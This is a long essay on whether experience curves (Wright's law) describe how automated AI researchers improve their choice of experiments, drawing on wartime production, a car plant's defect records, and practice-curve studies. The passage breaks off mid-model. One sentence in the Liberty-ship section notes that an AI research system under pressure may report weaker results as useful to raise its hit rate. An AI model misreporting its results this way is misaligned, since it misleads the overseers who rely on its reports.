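# Learning-by-doing and experience curves for automated AI researchers

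## What an experience curve is and how it could describe research judgment

An experience curve relates the unit cost of a product to the number of units its makers have produced so far. In many industries, the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time that total doubles. Economists call this pattern Wright's law, after the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright, who published it in 1936 using data on aircraft. Later studies found it in shipbuilding, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors.

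Whether research follows the same law is an open question. It now has practical importance because of automated researchers, AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human direction. Such a system might get better at choosing experiments as it runs more of them, much as an aircraft plant gets better at building aircraft. If it does, how much it improves with each doubling of the total number of experiments affects how fast automated research could speed up. It also matters whether a thousand copies working at once gain as much from their experiments as one system that runs the same number one after another.

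### Wright's law

The formula has two constants:

cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is the experience exponent. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), called the progress ratio. An "80% curve" has a progress ratio of 0.8 and b of about 0.32. In an example from Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), the eighth aircraft takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. On ordinary axes the curve drops steeply and then flattens, because each doubling takes as many units as all the production before it. On double logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −b, which makes it easy, perhaps too easy, to extend into the future.

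Exponents vary a good deal. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, cite a survey in which the vast majority of progress ratios lay between 60% and 95%, or b between about 0.07 and 0.7. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have an exponent near zero. (Economists often quote the fall per doubling and call it the "learning rate", a term that means something else in machine learning.)

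Wright wanted only to estimate the cost of the Nth airplane, so he put the airplane's sequence number on the horizontal axis, according to *Learning by New Experiences* (Mishina). One of his data series had fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* (Geanakoplos) reports that labour hours fell roughly as N^(−1/3), a progress ratio of 79%. Raw material costs fell far more slowly, on a 95% curve, and *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) suggests this may be because they were already close to their floor.

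The plot alone does not show that anyone learned anything. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and that only one of his three explanations is unambiguously organisational learning. The others fit ordinary economies of scale equally well. The name "experience curve" came later, from the Boston Consulting Group, which built its consulting business on the idea. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses "experience curve" for the plot, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law. Most writers use both names for the power law, but the distinction is worth keeping for research, where someone can draw the plot long before anyone knows its shape.

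The learning interpretation owes most to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Growth models of the 1950s treated technological progress as something that happened as time passed. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, Arrow (1962) called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and objected that they were not policy variables. He instead treated improvement as a by-product of production. A firm gains experience as it makes things, and that experience raises its productivity. Beaudry (2016), in *Growth and Learning-By-Doing*, credits Arrow with the first formal model of learning by doing, which is improvement that comes from carrying out an activity rather than from separate study or investment.

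Arrow also read the psychologists and, according to Geanakoplos, concluded that people learn by solving new problems and learn little from repeating old ones. This fits poorly with a formula that counts every unit the same. Way and colleagues note that Arrow's own model measured experience by cumulative investment. That measure arguably fits his conclusion better, because new equipment brings new problems.

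Mishina found something similar at Boeing's wartime B-17 bomber plant. Direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, and the simple formula fitted with b of 0.47. But learning seemed to stop when the plant cut back its output, even though it kept producing bombers. Mishina concluded that the plant learned when it had to do something it had never done before. He concedes that this is one plant, but the finding is still suggestive for research, because a researcher presumably learns less from a hundred near-identical experiments than from a hundred different ones.

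Even the choice of horizontal axis is open to dispute. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows why the effect of output is hard to distinguish from the effect of time when output grows exponentially at a steady rate.

### A curve for judgment

Economists have usually treated research as separate from learning by doing. Jovanovic (1995) describes the convention that invention comes from research and development, while improvement comes from experience. Drawing an experience curve for research means treating the choice of experiments as a productive activity that people or machines might get better at by doing it.

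Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before seeing the results. Suppose a researcher has fifty ideas for improving how a language model trains, and enough computing time to test five. Someone with good judgment picks five that are more likely than the rest to work or to settle a question. This skill is distinct from running experiments quickly and from drawing the right conclusions from them.

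The natural measure is the hit rate, the share of chosen experiments that give a useful result. Its inverse, experiments per useful result, plays the part that unit cost plays in a factory. The number of experiments the researcher has run or seen plays the part of cumulative output. So the hypothesis reads:

experiments per useful result = a × x^(−b)

Take an 80% curve and a researcher who, at a count of 100 experiments, needs 20 experiments for each useful result. At 200 the figure is 16, at 400 it is 12.8, and at 10,000, after about 6.6 doublings, it is about 4.5. The hit rate has gone from 5% to 22%. The same starting point with two other slopes shows how much depends on the exponent:

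| Progress ratio | b | At 100 | At 200 | At 400 | At 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% (Wright's raw materials) | 0.07 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 14 |
| 80% (roughly Wright's labour hours) | 0.32 | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| 72% (B-17 labour hours) | 0.47 | 20 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 |

These slopes come from factories, and research judgment may not have a slope in this range or follow a straight line at all. A hit rate cannot improve along a straight line forever, because each useful result takes at least one experiment (counting one result per experiment). The Boston Consulting Group, in a passage that Thompson quotes, claimed that the decline in cost has no such limit and "goes on in time without limit". The 80% curve in the example reaches one experiment per useful result at about 1.1 million experiments, and the 72% curve at about 57,000. A large population of AI systems could run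 that many experiments, so the curve would have to bend before then.

The hit rate also depends on what counts as useful. A failed experiment that rules out a whole line of work may be worth more than a small success. A researcher can also raise the hit rate by choosing only safe experiments with nearly certain outcomes, which is close to the opposite of good judgment. The hit rate therefore tracks judgment only if the definition of "useful" stays fixed and excludes results that were nearly certain in advance.

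### Better products and better judgment

This section is about how an AI researcher gets better at choosing experiments. Much of what looks like this kind of learning is improvement in the product the AI is working on. Suppose an AI system works on a training script, the program that trains a model, and cuts its running time from 60 minutes to 40 over 200 experiments. The faster script doesn't mean that the system chose its 200th experiment any better than its first. A blind search that changes settings at random and keeps whatever works would also produce a falling curve, because the best result so far can't get worse.

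The money spent per useful result equals the number of experiments per useful result multiplied by the cost of an experiment, so it can fall because judgment improves or because experiments get cheaper. A script that runs twice as fast halves the cost of an experiment without changing how many are needed, so a laboratory that tracks only its spending will record a gain unrelated to judgment. The two factors can also move in opposite directions. When experiments get cheaper, it makes sense to try more long shots, which lowers the hit rate even if judgment hasn't worsened.

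Energy economists have run into a related problem. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, a 2021 paper on forecasting technology costs, separates learning by doing, which scales with production, from learning by research, which scales with the research budget. A cost model with experience as its only input attributes the gains from research spending to experience, so it overestimates the effect of doing. For automated researchers, the same problem arises when a developer switches to a stronger AI model halfway through a project. The hit rate may jump, but the jump comes from a separate investment in the new model. An experience curve fitted across the switch would overstate how fast the system learns from experience.

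The opposite error is also possible. A hit rate can fall while judgment improves, because researchers use up the easy results first. Suppose a blind search draws experiments at random from a fixed pool, and an experiment counts as useful if it beats every earlier one. The chance that the nth draw is useful is 1/n, which is one in ten at the tenth experiment and one in a thousand at the thousandth. If a researcher's hit rate is 20% around the tenth experiment and 1% around the thousandth, it has fallen twentyfold, but the researcher has gone from twice as good as blind search to ten times as good.

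If judgment alone would cut experiments per useful result as x^(−b), while the thinning pool raises them as x^c, the measured exponent is b − c. With b at 0.32 and c at 0.5, experiments per useful result would rise by about 13% per doubling, and a reader of the plot would conclude that the researcher was getting worse. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* discusses a similar problem in a set of industrial estimates, where a large fraction of the exponents were negative, as if experience raised costs. It attributes much of the distortion to factors other than cumulative production.

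The remedy is to compare choosers on the same pool of problems. This is hard with people, since nobody can give today's problems to a scientist as she was ten years ago. In principle, it is fairly easy with an AI system, because a developer can save a copy before the system gains experience, have both versions choose from the same candidates, and count each version's hits.

### Where an AI system keeps its experience

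That comparison requires knowing where the experience is stored. A human researcher keeps it in memory and a notebook, while an AI system built on a language model can keep it in three places that work quite differently.

A model's context is the text it can use as it works, including the instructions, the code and the results so far. Anything in the context can influence the model's next choice. But the context has a limited length and disappears when the session ends. A system with no other memory would start each session at the bottom of its experience curve, so a plot of its performance over many sessions would have a sawtooth shape.

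Written notes are files outside the model that a later session or another copy can open. They remain after a session ends, but they contain only what the system wrote down, and a later session has to find the right note and act on it. Experienced scientists can rarely put their feel for a promising experiment into a lab notebook, and an AI system may have the same difficulty with its notes.

The weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. They do not change while the system works, only when someone trains the model further, and every copy of the new version then has the change. Experience stored in the weights would therefore raise judgment in steps. It also makes Arrow's definition slightly harder to apply. If the developer trains on the system's own experiment records, the lesson is a by-product of doing research, though the training run costs money. The gain counts as learning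 by research if the training uses other material. In any of the three stores, some experience will also go out of date as the field moves on, so the amount that is still useful can be smaller than the amount counted.

Copying an AI researcher complicates the experiment count, because the same total can produce different amounts of improvement. Suppose the researcher on the 80% curve, who has run 100 experiments and now needs 20 per useful result, gets 9,900 more, for a total of 10,000. If one system runs them one after another and retains everything, it collects about 1,660 useful results and finishes at 4.5 experiments per result. If 99 copies run 100 experiments each and share nothing, each copy reaches a count of only 200. Together they collect about 560 useful results, and each finishes at 16 experiments per result. If 9,900 copies run one experiment each in a single round, they collect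 495 useful results, the same number as a researcher who never improved, because they chose every experiment before seeing any of the new results.

Pooling the results afterwards may or may not bring that last group's successor down to 4.5. That depends on whether experiments chosen independently are as informative as experiments that build on one another, which the parallelisation exponent measures.

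Human scientists also work in parallel, but a laboratory that wants a hundred more has to find and train them, and they arrive with different educations and hunches. Copies of an AI system start with the same weights. Given the same notes and question, they may well pick much the same experiments, so a hundred results can contain far fewer than a hundred distinct lessons. But the copies can exchange complete records of their work, while a human expert needs years to teach a student even part of what she knows. The developer can also decide from one day to the next whether to run one copy for a thousand rounds or a thousand copies for one round, which a research director can't do with human staff.

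## Factory and industry records: does cumulative output cause the improvement?

Costs can fall as cumulative output rises even if experience has no effect on them. Better machines, materials and ideas may arrive from elsewhere over time, or lower costs may be raising output, because falling prices attract more buyers. The same doubt applies to automated research. If running experiments improves research judgment, a developer can speed up the improvement by running ten times as many this year. But if judgment improves over time because other people publish better methods or release better models, the extra experiments will produce more results without improving judgment.

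Economists have tried to separate these causes in production data since at least the 1960s. They have also measured how much experience passes from one shift, plant or firm to another and how quickly it fades. A developer running many copies of an AI researcher would want to know both.

### Count or calendar time

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* credits Sahal (1979) with the observation that two exponential trends are enough to produce Wright's law. Suppose cumulative output x grows at a steady rate r and cost falls at a steady rate μ:

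x = x₀ × e^(rt)

cost = c₀ × e^(−μt)

Solving the first equation for time gives t = ln(x/x₀)/r. Putting that into the second gives

cost = c₀ × (x/x₀)^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law with an experience exponent of b = μ/r. The derivation works even if output has no effect on cost.

In 41 years of data on solar panels, the logarithm of price fell by 0.121 a year on average, while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio of these rates is 0.38, the same as the exponent from a regression of price on cumulative production. Milk, for which the dataset has a performance measure but no cost series, improved by only about 2% a year, but its cumulative production grew even more slowly, by about 0.7% a year. The regression gives milk an exponent of 2.6, against 0.85 for transistors. Taken literally, these exponents mean that dairy farming learned three times as fast as the semiconductor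 industry. Milk's exponent is high partly because of a correction for production before the records began, which is large for products whose output grows slowly.

Nagy and colleagues (2013) estimated μ, r and b separately for a very similar set of technologies and found that b was close to μ/r in most of them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the exercise for 51 technologies, then tested the experience curve and a plain time trend as forecasts. Each test fitted both to six years of data and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. The experience curve did only slightly better than the time trend, even though it was given the true future output. When one forecast missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Alberth (2008) had found the experience curve vastly superior, but the later studies used a different method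 and different data.

The two rules are so hard to separate because cumulative output is a running total, and a running total smooths out booms and slumps. If output grows at an average rate g with random swings, then approximately

variance of growth in the total = variance of growth in output × tanh(g/2)

When output grows 10% a year, cumulative output has only about 5% of the variance of output itself, so it follows an almost steady trend over time. A regression can show whether costs track cumulative output or time only if the two diverge, and in most industries they rarely do. A laboratory whose computing budget grows at a steady rate would have the same difficulty separating its count of experiments from time.

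Demand adds a further complication. Nordhaus (2014) wrote down a small model in which cost falls with experience at exponent b and also falls with time at rate a, for outside reasons. Buyers respond to the price, purchasing ε percent more for each 1% that it falls, and demand also grows at a rate d of its own. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative output in this world will measure

measured exponent = (a + bd) / (aε + d)

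This equals b only when a is zero. Suppose experience has no effect (b = 0), demand does not grow on its own (d = 0), costs fall 5% a year for outside reasons, and ε is 2. Output then grows by 10% a year because the product keeps getting cheaper. The plotted curve has an exponent of 0.5, or a progress ratio of 71%, which is steeper than Wright's curve for aircraft even though experience did nothing to lower costs. A similar problem arises in research because a laboratory will tend to give more computing time to the systems whose results are already improving.

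### Production during the Second World War

To separate the effect of cumulative output from that of time, economists need a period when output changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, orders followed battlefield needs, and production later levelled off and fell. Output therefore did not grow at a steady exponential rate, and price had little influence on how much the armed forces bought in total.

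Lafond and colleagues give the example of the M-20, an armoured car that Ford began building in May 1943. Monthly output reached 400 by September and had fallen sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously throughout, and when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes, they lie close to a straight line. At Boeing's B-17 plant, by contrast, Mishina found that learning seemed to stop when output fell. Lafond and colleagues note that the B-17 result does not generalise to their wider data.

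The wider data come in three sets. The first has monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 products from Ford's archive. A second set covers 523 military products, with one early and one late unit cost for each, which Greenwald found in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third consists of price indices for War Department contracts. For the first and third sets, the main regression takes the form

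monthly fall in log cost = a + b × monthly growth in log experience

Here a is the improvement that would have happened if experience had not grown. The second set has only two cost figures per product, so the regression compares products whose experience grew by different amounts between the two dates.

| Records | b without a time trend | b with a time trend | Progress ratio with a time trend | Share of the cost fall attributed to time |
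| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour hours (152 series) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 86% | 33% |
| Unit costs (523 products) | 0.10 | 0.055 | 96% | 60% |
| Contract prices (7 series) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 93% | 54% |

Adding a time trend reduces the estimated effect of experience but doesn't eliminate it. Without the trend, the experience exponent is about 17% too high for labour hours and nearly 80% too high in the other two data sets. Monthly output had almost no effect of its own, which counts against the view that experience curves are really economies of scale. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress contributed in roughly similar proportions.

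The labour-hours result is the most reliable of these estimates and holds under most changes of method. The contract-price result is less reliable. Its exponent is not statistically significant in the version shown here, and the effect of experience disappears when each branch of the War Department gets its own time trend (though the estimates are then too imprecise to rule out the original value). Firms' experience before the war is also unknown, and under many alternative assumptions time accounts for more of the improvement. Lafond and colleagues find that time's share does not exceed about 70% unless the assumptions become implausible. Products also differ so much that an average exponent is a poor guide to any particular one.

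The result matters to anyone who plans to accelerate research by running more experiments, because extra experiments increase only the part of the improvement that comes from experience. Suppose an AI system's experiments per useful result halve in a year while its cumulative experiments grow eightfold, and half of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale) comes from time. A plot against cumulative experiments alone gives b = 1/3, so a developer who managed sixty-fourfold growth in one year would expect experiments per useful result to fall to a quarter of the starting level. The exponent for experience is actually 1/6, so experience would reduce them only to half, and the year's time effect would bring them down to about 35%.

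In this study, "experience" also covers more than learning by doing. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending, so they could not distinguish a plant that learned from its own production from one whose engineers ran more development projects as orders grew. They cite Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), who studied a chemicals producer and found that cost followed experience most closely for products with specific research projects behind them. Expected sales may have justified the research, which may then have cut costs.

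### Liberty ships and the role of capital

Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels built in American yards, were long a favourite example of learning by doing. One set of government records lists 2,458 of them between December 1941 and December 1944, and labour hours per ship fell steeply over that period. Rapping (1965) attributed the fall to learning by the workers and the yards.

Thompson used National Archives data that Rapping did not have, on investment in equipment and on the quality of the ships. In a draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) concluded that more capital per worker, lower quality, and changes in production technology and capacity use explained virtually all the gain in labour productivity. In the abstract of the published article, Thompson (2001) concluded more cautiously that the estimated rate of learning is sensitive to the new capital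 data and that the yards achieved part of the gain at the expense of quality.

Labour hours per ship fall when a yard buys more cranes, and an economist who has no data on cranes will attribute the fall to learning. Bahk and Gort (1993) found a similar problem in a larger group of plants. When they added the age of each plant's equipment to the regression, the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed, which suggests that much of the improvement economists attribute to the passage of time comes from newer machines.

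For an automated researcher, a stronger underlying model or a larger computing budget per experiment is the closest equivalent to a new crane. Quality can fall here too, because a research system under pressure to report useful results can report weaker ones, and its hit rate will rise unless somebody checks them.

### Learning inside a car plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a setting where Thompson's objection is much weaker. They obtained a year of records from a major carmaker's assembly plant, covering nearly 200,000 cars and several hundred operations on each. The plant had just switched to a redesigned car and a new way of organising its workers. Its equipment was in place before production began and stayed essentially the same all year.

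They measured defects per car rather than cost, because cost depends largely on the speed of the line, which varied with demand and holidays. Defects fell from about 70 per car at the start to about 20 after eight weeks and about 10 by the end of the year. An experience curve fitted to the weekly data has an exponent of 0.28, and cumulative production alone accounts for 96% of the variation in log defects. Cumulative production grew a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, and the curve predicts that such an increase would reduce defects from 70 to 19 per car, close to the observed 20.

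Adding a time trend did not weaken the effect of experience. With production held constant, defects rose slightly over time. Within one plant and one year, then, the number of cars built predicts defects much better than elapsed time does. This is to be expected when so little else had time to change, and it is consistent with the wartime result, where many outside improvements could arrive over several years.

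Levitt and colleagues also looked at the company's own quality audits, to rule out the possibility that defect counts fell because workers stopped reporting problems as the year went on. Inspectors examined 15 to 20 randomly chosen cars a day, and the audit scores improved by about 70% over the first eight to ten weeks, much like the defect counts. The most serious kind of defect declined fastest, which suggests that someone was deciding what to fix first.

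Levitt and colleagues therefore think experience gives managers an opportunity to improve a plant but doesn't improve it by itself. They also raise the possibility that the experience curve is partly a side effect. A firm with a new product may run the line slowly while its staff find and fix problems, then speed up as the problems disappear. In that case, growing knowledge would both reduce defects and raise output, and cumulative output would only be a convenient proxy for knowledge.

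Some defect patterns at the plant never improved. A defect on one car raised the defect rate of the next 15 cars on the line, and this effect was as strong at the end of the year as at the beginning. A fifth of the assembly stations produced more than 80% of all defects, and they remained largely the same stations. The smooth curve for the whole plant sums hundreds of operations that may have improved at quite different rates, or hardly at all.

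### Pooling between shifts, yards and firms

The car plant added a second shift seven weeks after the first one began. The new workers watched the first shift for a week before they started building cars. The second shift's defect rate was at or below the first's from the start, and it averaged 5 to 10% lower over the year. If each shift had to learn from its own production, the second should have started near 70 defects per car.

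That looks like nearly perfect pooling, although the transfer had a price. While the second shift built up its output, the first shift had roughly 15% more defects than its own experience would predict, perhaps because the plant moved staff and attention to the newcomers. (The estimate is statistically significant only in the daily data.)

It is less clear what the second shift received. Levitt and colleagues argue that the gains were in the plant's equipment and organisation rather than in individual workers' knowledge, partly because absenteeism had only a small effect on defects. When the first shift repaired a badly adjusted machine, the second shift benefited too. New workers can benefit from improvements like this without learning anything themselves. Similarly, a new copy of an AI researcher could inherit debugged code and reliable measuring tools. It would get more done than the first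 copy did at the start, but it might not choose better experiments.

The second shift also provides little evidence about simultaneous learning. It received seven weeks of existing experience, whereas the parallelisation exponent depends on what two groups gain from each other while both are working. Levitt and colleagues tried to estimate this gain by giving separate weights to a shift's own production and the other shift's production. They could not separate the effects of the two because the shifts soon produced similar numbers of cars, a problem similar to Sahal's.

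Evidence from separate plants and companies is more mixed. Lafond and colleagues summarise several of the best-known studies:

- In the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, Irwin and Klenow (1994) found strong spillovers between firms, including firms in different countries. But experience with one generation of chip helped with the next in only two of the seven cases they examined.
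- Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found only mild spillovers between wartime shipyards.
- Thornton and Thompson (2001) used data on 57 types of ship and concluded that spillovers within and between yards could be quite important, though the answer depended on how they measured experience.

Lafond and colleagues added total war production to their regressions to test whether firms learned from the rest of the war effort, but the effects were inconsistent and rarely significant. Searle (1945) observed that the rate of improvement differed more between shipyards than between types of vessel in the same yard. If experience had passed freely between yards, we would expect their rates to be more similar. The difference may come from management, which is harder to copy from another yard than drawings are.

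Rival chipmakers on different continents apparently learned more from each other than shipyards working for the same government did, so distance between organisations doesn't explain the whole pattern. How much of what people learn can spread beyond their own workplace may matter more. Other firms can get some information about how a chip was made from the chip itself and from the machines that suppliers sell to every firm. There are few similar ways to learn how a well-run shipyard works. This explanation is a guess, and the studies differ in too many other ways to test it.

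Copies of an AI system that share a file store are more like two shifts in one building than two companies, so one might expect them to share what they learn easily. The evidence from the car plant supports this for tools and procedures. Whether it also holds for judgment is still unknown, because none of these studies measured how well people chose what to try.

### New products and old experience

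A second natural experiment at the same plant had quite a different result. The plant introduced a second version of the car 17 weeks into production and a third 13 weeks after that. All three shared a platform and had similar frames and engines, though some buyers might not have realised the cars were related.

Defects on the first version of the car had fallen by 85% by the time the second version arrived. The second version started with a much higher defect rate than the first had by then, though below the first's starting rate, and took four weeks to catch up. The third version never caught up that year, averaging about 16 defects per car over the last 12 weeks, compared with about 8 for the other two.

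Introducing a new version could also raise defects on an older one. Defects on the first version rose by a little under 10% during the second version's start-up and by almost 30% during the third's. The third version was a specialised form of the first, so defects probably rose because both relied on the same people to solve problems. The second version, which was less closely related to the third, had no measurable setback when the third started up.

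Experience at this plant therefore passed easily to new workers doing the same job, but only partly carried over when existing workers started a new one. Irwin and Klenow found a similar pattern in chips, with strong transfer between firms and weak transfer between generations. Benkard (2000) did find transfer between two generations of Lockheed airliners, so the weak result for chips is not universal. But in research, the job is usually new. Groups repeat experiments they fully understand to check their equipment, and they need judgment for experiments whose outcome nobody knows yet.

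A rough calculation shows how much transfer between topics matters. The researcher on the 80% curve from the previous section needs 20 experiments per useful result at a count of 100 and 4.5 at a count of 10,000. If the 10,000 experiments are spread equally over five topics and nothing transfers between them, the researcher has a count of 2,000 in each topic and needs about 7.6 experiments per useful result, or two thirds more. With fifty topics, the count in each is 200 and the figure is 16. The second and third versions of the car fell somewhere between full transfer and no transfer.

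This gives a laboratory a reason to specialise. Way and colleagues explain that concentrating effort on one activity makes that effort more effective, but spreading it protects against failure. When learning is strong, the best plan in their model is often to put most of the money into one technology or the other, and an even split can be worse than concentrating on either. If judgment turns out to be specific to a topic, a developer with a fixed number of experiments might face a similar choice between a few topics and many.

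### How quickly plants forget

In a cumulative count, the experience of building the first car counts as much today as it did on the day the plant built it. Economists who doubt this replace the total with a stock of experience that loses a fixed share each period, as workers leave or procedures fall out of use.

Levitt and colleagues estimated such a model for the car plant. In the weekly data, the plant kept 96.5% of its experience from one week to the next. In the daily data, it kept 98.5% from one day to the next, or about 92.7% over a working week. The plant was losing between 3 and 7% of its experience each week. If production did not replace these losses, half of the initial stock would be gone in roughly 9 to 19 weeks, and only 3 to 20% would remain after a 45-week year.

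The evidence for these dramatic numbers is thin. The forgetting model explains less than 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in the weekly data, and about 1.2 points more in the daily data, than a model with a simple time trend and no forgetting. Defect rates were higher on Mondays than on any other working day, which would fit forgetting over the weekend, but Levitt and colleagues point out that Mondays probably have other problems too.

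The wartime records don't settle the question either. When Lafond and colleagues let experience depreciate, the fit improved only a little and time accounted for a somewhat larger share of the improvement. The effects of forgetting are hard to separate from those of calendar time, because a plant that loses know-how performs worse each month, and a time trend can absorb that decline. Benkard's work on airliners, a standard reference on organisational forgetting, is also among the studies in which adding a time trend made the estimates unstable.

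Evidence from individual plants on whether factories forget is mixed. Forgetting could explain why the B-17 plant stopped improving after its output fell, since building fewer bombers may have only replaced the experience the plant was losing. But output of the M-20 armoured car fell even more sharply, and labour hours per car kept falling. It seems reasonable to believe that plants lose some experience, but a precise weekly rate from one car factory needs a wide margin of error when used to model anything else.

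An AI system's experience is more likely to lose value because the field changes than because the system forgets. Its weights and files don't decay over a weekend, and it has no staff who resign. But a correct, well-preserved result about last year's models may still be a poor guide to this year's. The arrival of a new version at the car plant is therefore probably a better comparison than the Monday shift.

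### Applying the factory results to research

The production records make it hard to dismiss experience as a stand-in for time. Experience kept a substantial effect in most of the wartime estimates and nearly all of the effect in the car plant. But these records all measure the cost or quality of a product that changed little, whereas research judgment means choosing what to do next.

The car plant's staff came closest to such a choice when they decided which faults to repair. They evidently gave priority to the serious ones. A plant that does this will improve quickly at first and slowly later, because the remaining faults are smaller or harder to fix. It would follow this familiar curve even if its managers got no better at choosing repairs between August and June. To learn whether the managers' judgment improved, Levitt and colleagues would have needed a record of the repairs they considered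 and rejected, and some idea of what those repairs would have achieved. Factories don't keep such records, but an automated researcher could log every experiment it considers, and a developer could later run a sample of the ones it rejected.

A developer can also deliberately separate the effect of cumulative output from the effect of time. Lafond and colleagues had to use production data from World War II to find output that rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost, and even then factories kept getting new machines and outside ideas. With an AI system, the developer can keep the model, the tools and the available literature fixed and vary only the number of experiments that each copy runs.

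## Practice and career records: do people's research judgments follow the curve?

The factory records describe organisations that became better at making a product. Records of people come closer to research judgment, because some follow scientists who apply for grants, publish papers or choose drugs to test. But few of these records include a hit rate. Most measure a proxy, such as speed, reviewers' scores or citations, which can improve without anyone choosing better experiments.

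### Practice curves and the averaging problem

Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) proposed a general power law of practice, psychology's version of Wright's law, after collecting studies of people practising tasks as different as tracing shapes in a mirror, making cigars and reading inverted text. Times and errors fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) disputed the law because an exponential curve fitted individual learners' data better. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, call the early power law an artefact of averaging over such learners.

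The two laws differ in how much each attempt reduces avoidable time, which is the time an attempt takes beyond the learner's eventual best. On an exponential curve, every attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable time. On a power curve with exponent b, the nth attempt removes a fraction of about b/n, so the fraction falls from about b/10 on the tenth attempt to about b/100 on the hundredth.

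Three invented learners show how averaging exponential learning curves can approximate a power law. Ann starts with 100 minutes of avoidable time and halves it every 2 attempts. Ben starts with 30 and halves it every 20, and Cal starts with 10 and halves it every 200.

| Attempts | Ann | Ben | Cal | Average | Share of the average left after the doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50.0 | 28.0 | 9.9 | 29.3 | |
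| 4 | 25.0 | 26.1 | 9.9 | 20.3 | 69% |
| 8 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 63% |
| 16 | 0.4 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 70% |
| 32 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 70% |
| 64 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 60% |
| 128 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 60% |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 61% |

Each learner's avoidable time falls exponentially, yet the average of the three stays close to a 65% curve for seven doublings, because Ann's improvement dominates early, Ben's in the middle and Cal's at the end. After that, the average falls well below the curve. At 2,048 attempts, the 65% curve gives about 0.4 minutes of avoidable time, whereas the three learners would average less than 0.003 minutes.

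Anderson (1999) lists further doubts about the power law. Heathcote and Mewhort noted in 1995 that most power-law fits left out the floor, the best performance a learner can ever reach, and that an exponential may fit better once the floor is included. A curve for research judgment has such a floor, at one experiment per useful result. Rickard (1997) argued that the power law holds only approximately when people change strategy partway through. Newell, Mayer-Kress and Liu, in *Human learning*, discuss the possibility that the power law is a sum of exponentials with different time scales. A single learner could produce such a sum if some parts of the task are quicker to learn than others.

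Even the plain exponential may be too simple. Both laws assume improvement is fastest at the start. *Refining the Law of Practice* found that a delayed exponential, with a slow start before rapid gains, did better in a clear majority of the experimental set-ups it examined. A short test could therefore miss learning that starts later.

The shape of the curve matters a good deal for extrapolation to automated researchers. If judgment follows a power law, going from 10,000 experiments to a million brings the same proportional gain as going from 100 to 10,000, because both are hundredfold increases. If it follows an exponential towards a floor, going from 10,000 to a million may bring almost nothing. Copies of one model should differ less from one another than Ann, Ben and Cal do, but a developer who averages over many research topics, some quick to learn and some slow, could still get a power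 law that holds for none of them.

### Learning from rejected grants

Practice tasks repeat the same problem, but a scientist whose grant application fails has to decide what to change before trying again. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, followed people through repeated failures. Their data include 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists between 1985 and 2015 for the R01, the most common research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. They also include 58,111 start-ups, where success meant a stock-market flotation or a high-value sale, and 170,350 terrorist attacks, where success meant at least one death.

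Yin and colleagues found that neither luck alone nor steady learning by everybody explains the strings of failures that come before a success. Attempts improved between the first attempt and the last failure before a success, which would not happen if success came by luck alone (for start-ups, the improvement fell just short of the usual significance threshold). But the strings were longer than luck predicts, and steady learning by everybody would have made them shorter.

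Their model treats each attempt as a bundle of components. In a grant application these might be the budget, the preliminary data and the data management plan. Each component has a score between 0 and 1. On every new attempt, the applicant looks back at the last m attempts and finds the best version of each component, with score x\*. The applicant then writes a new version with probability

p = (1 − x\*)^α

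and otherwise reuses the best one. A new version takes time and gets a random score. The constant α sets how readily someone leaves a good component alone.

With no memory (m = 0), nothing improves. With unlimited memory, the time spent on the nth attempt falls as n^(−γ), where γ = α/(α + 1), which has the form of Wright's law. The exponent stays at zero until m passes 1/α, rather than rising gradually as memory lengthens. This is because the applicant loses a good version only after replacing it m times in a row, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(αm) for a version with score x. Such a version survives for a time that grows roughly as (1 − x)^(−αm). Averaged over all possible scores, this lifetime is finite when m is below 1/α and infinite when it is above.

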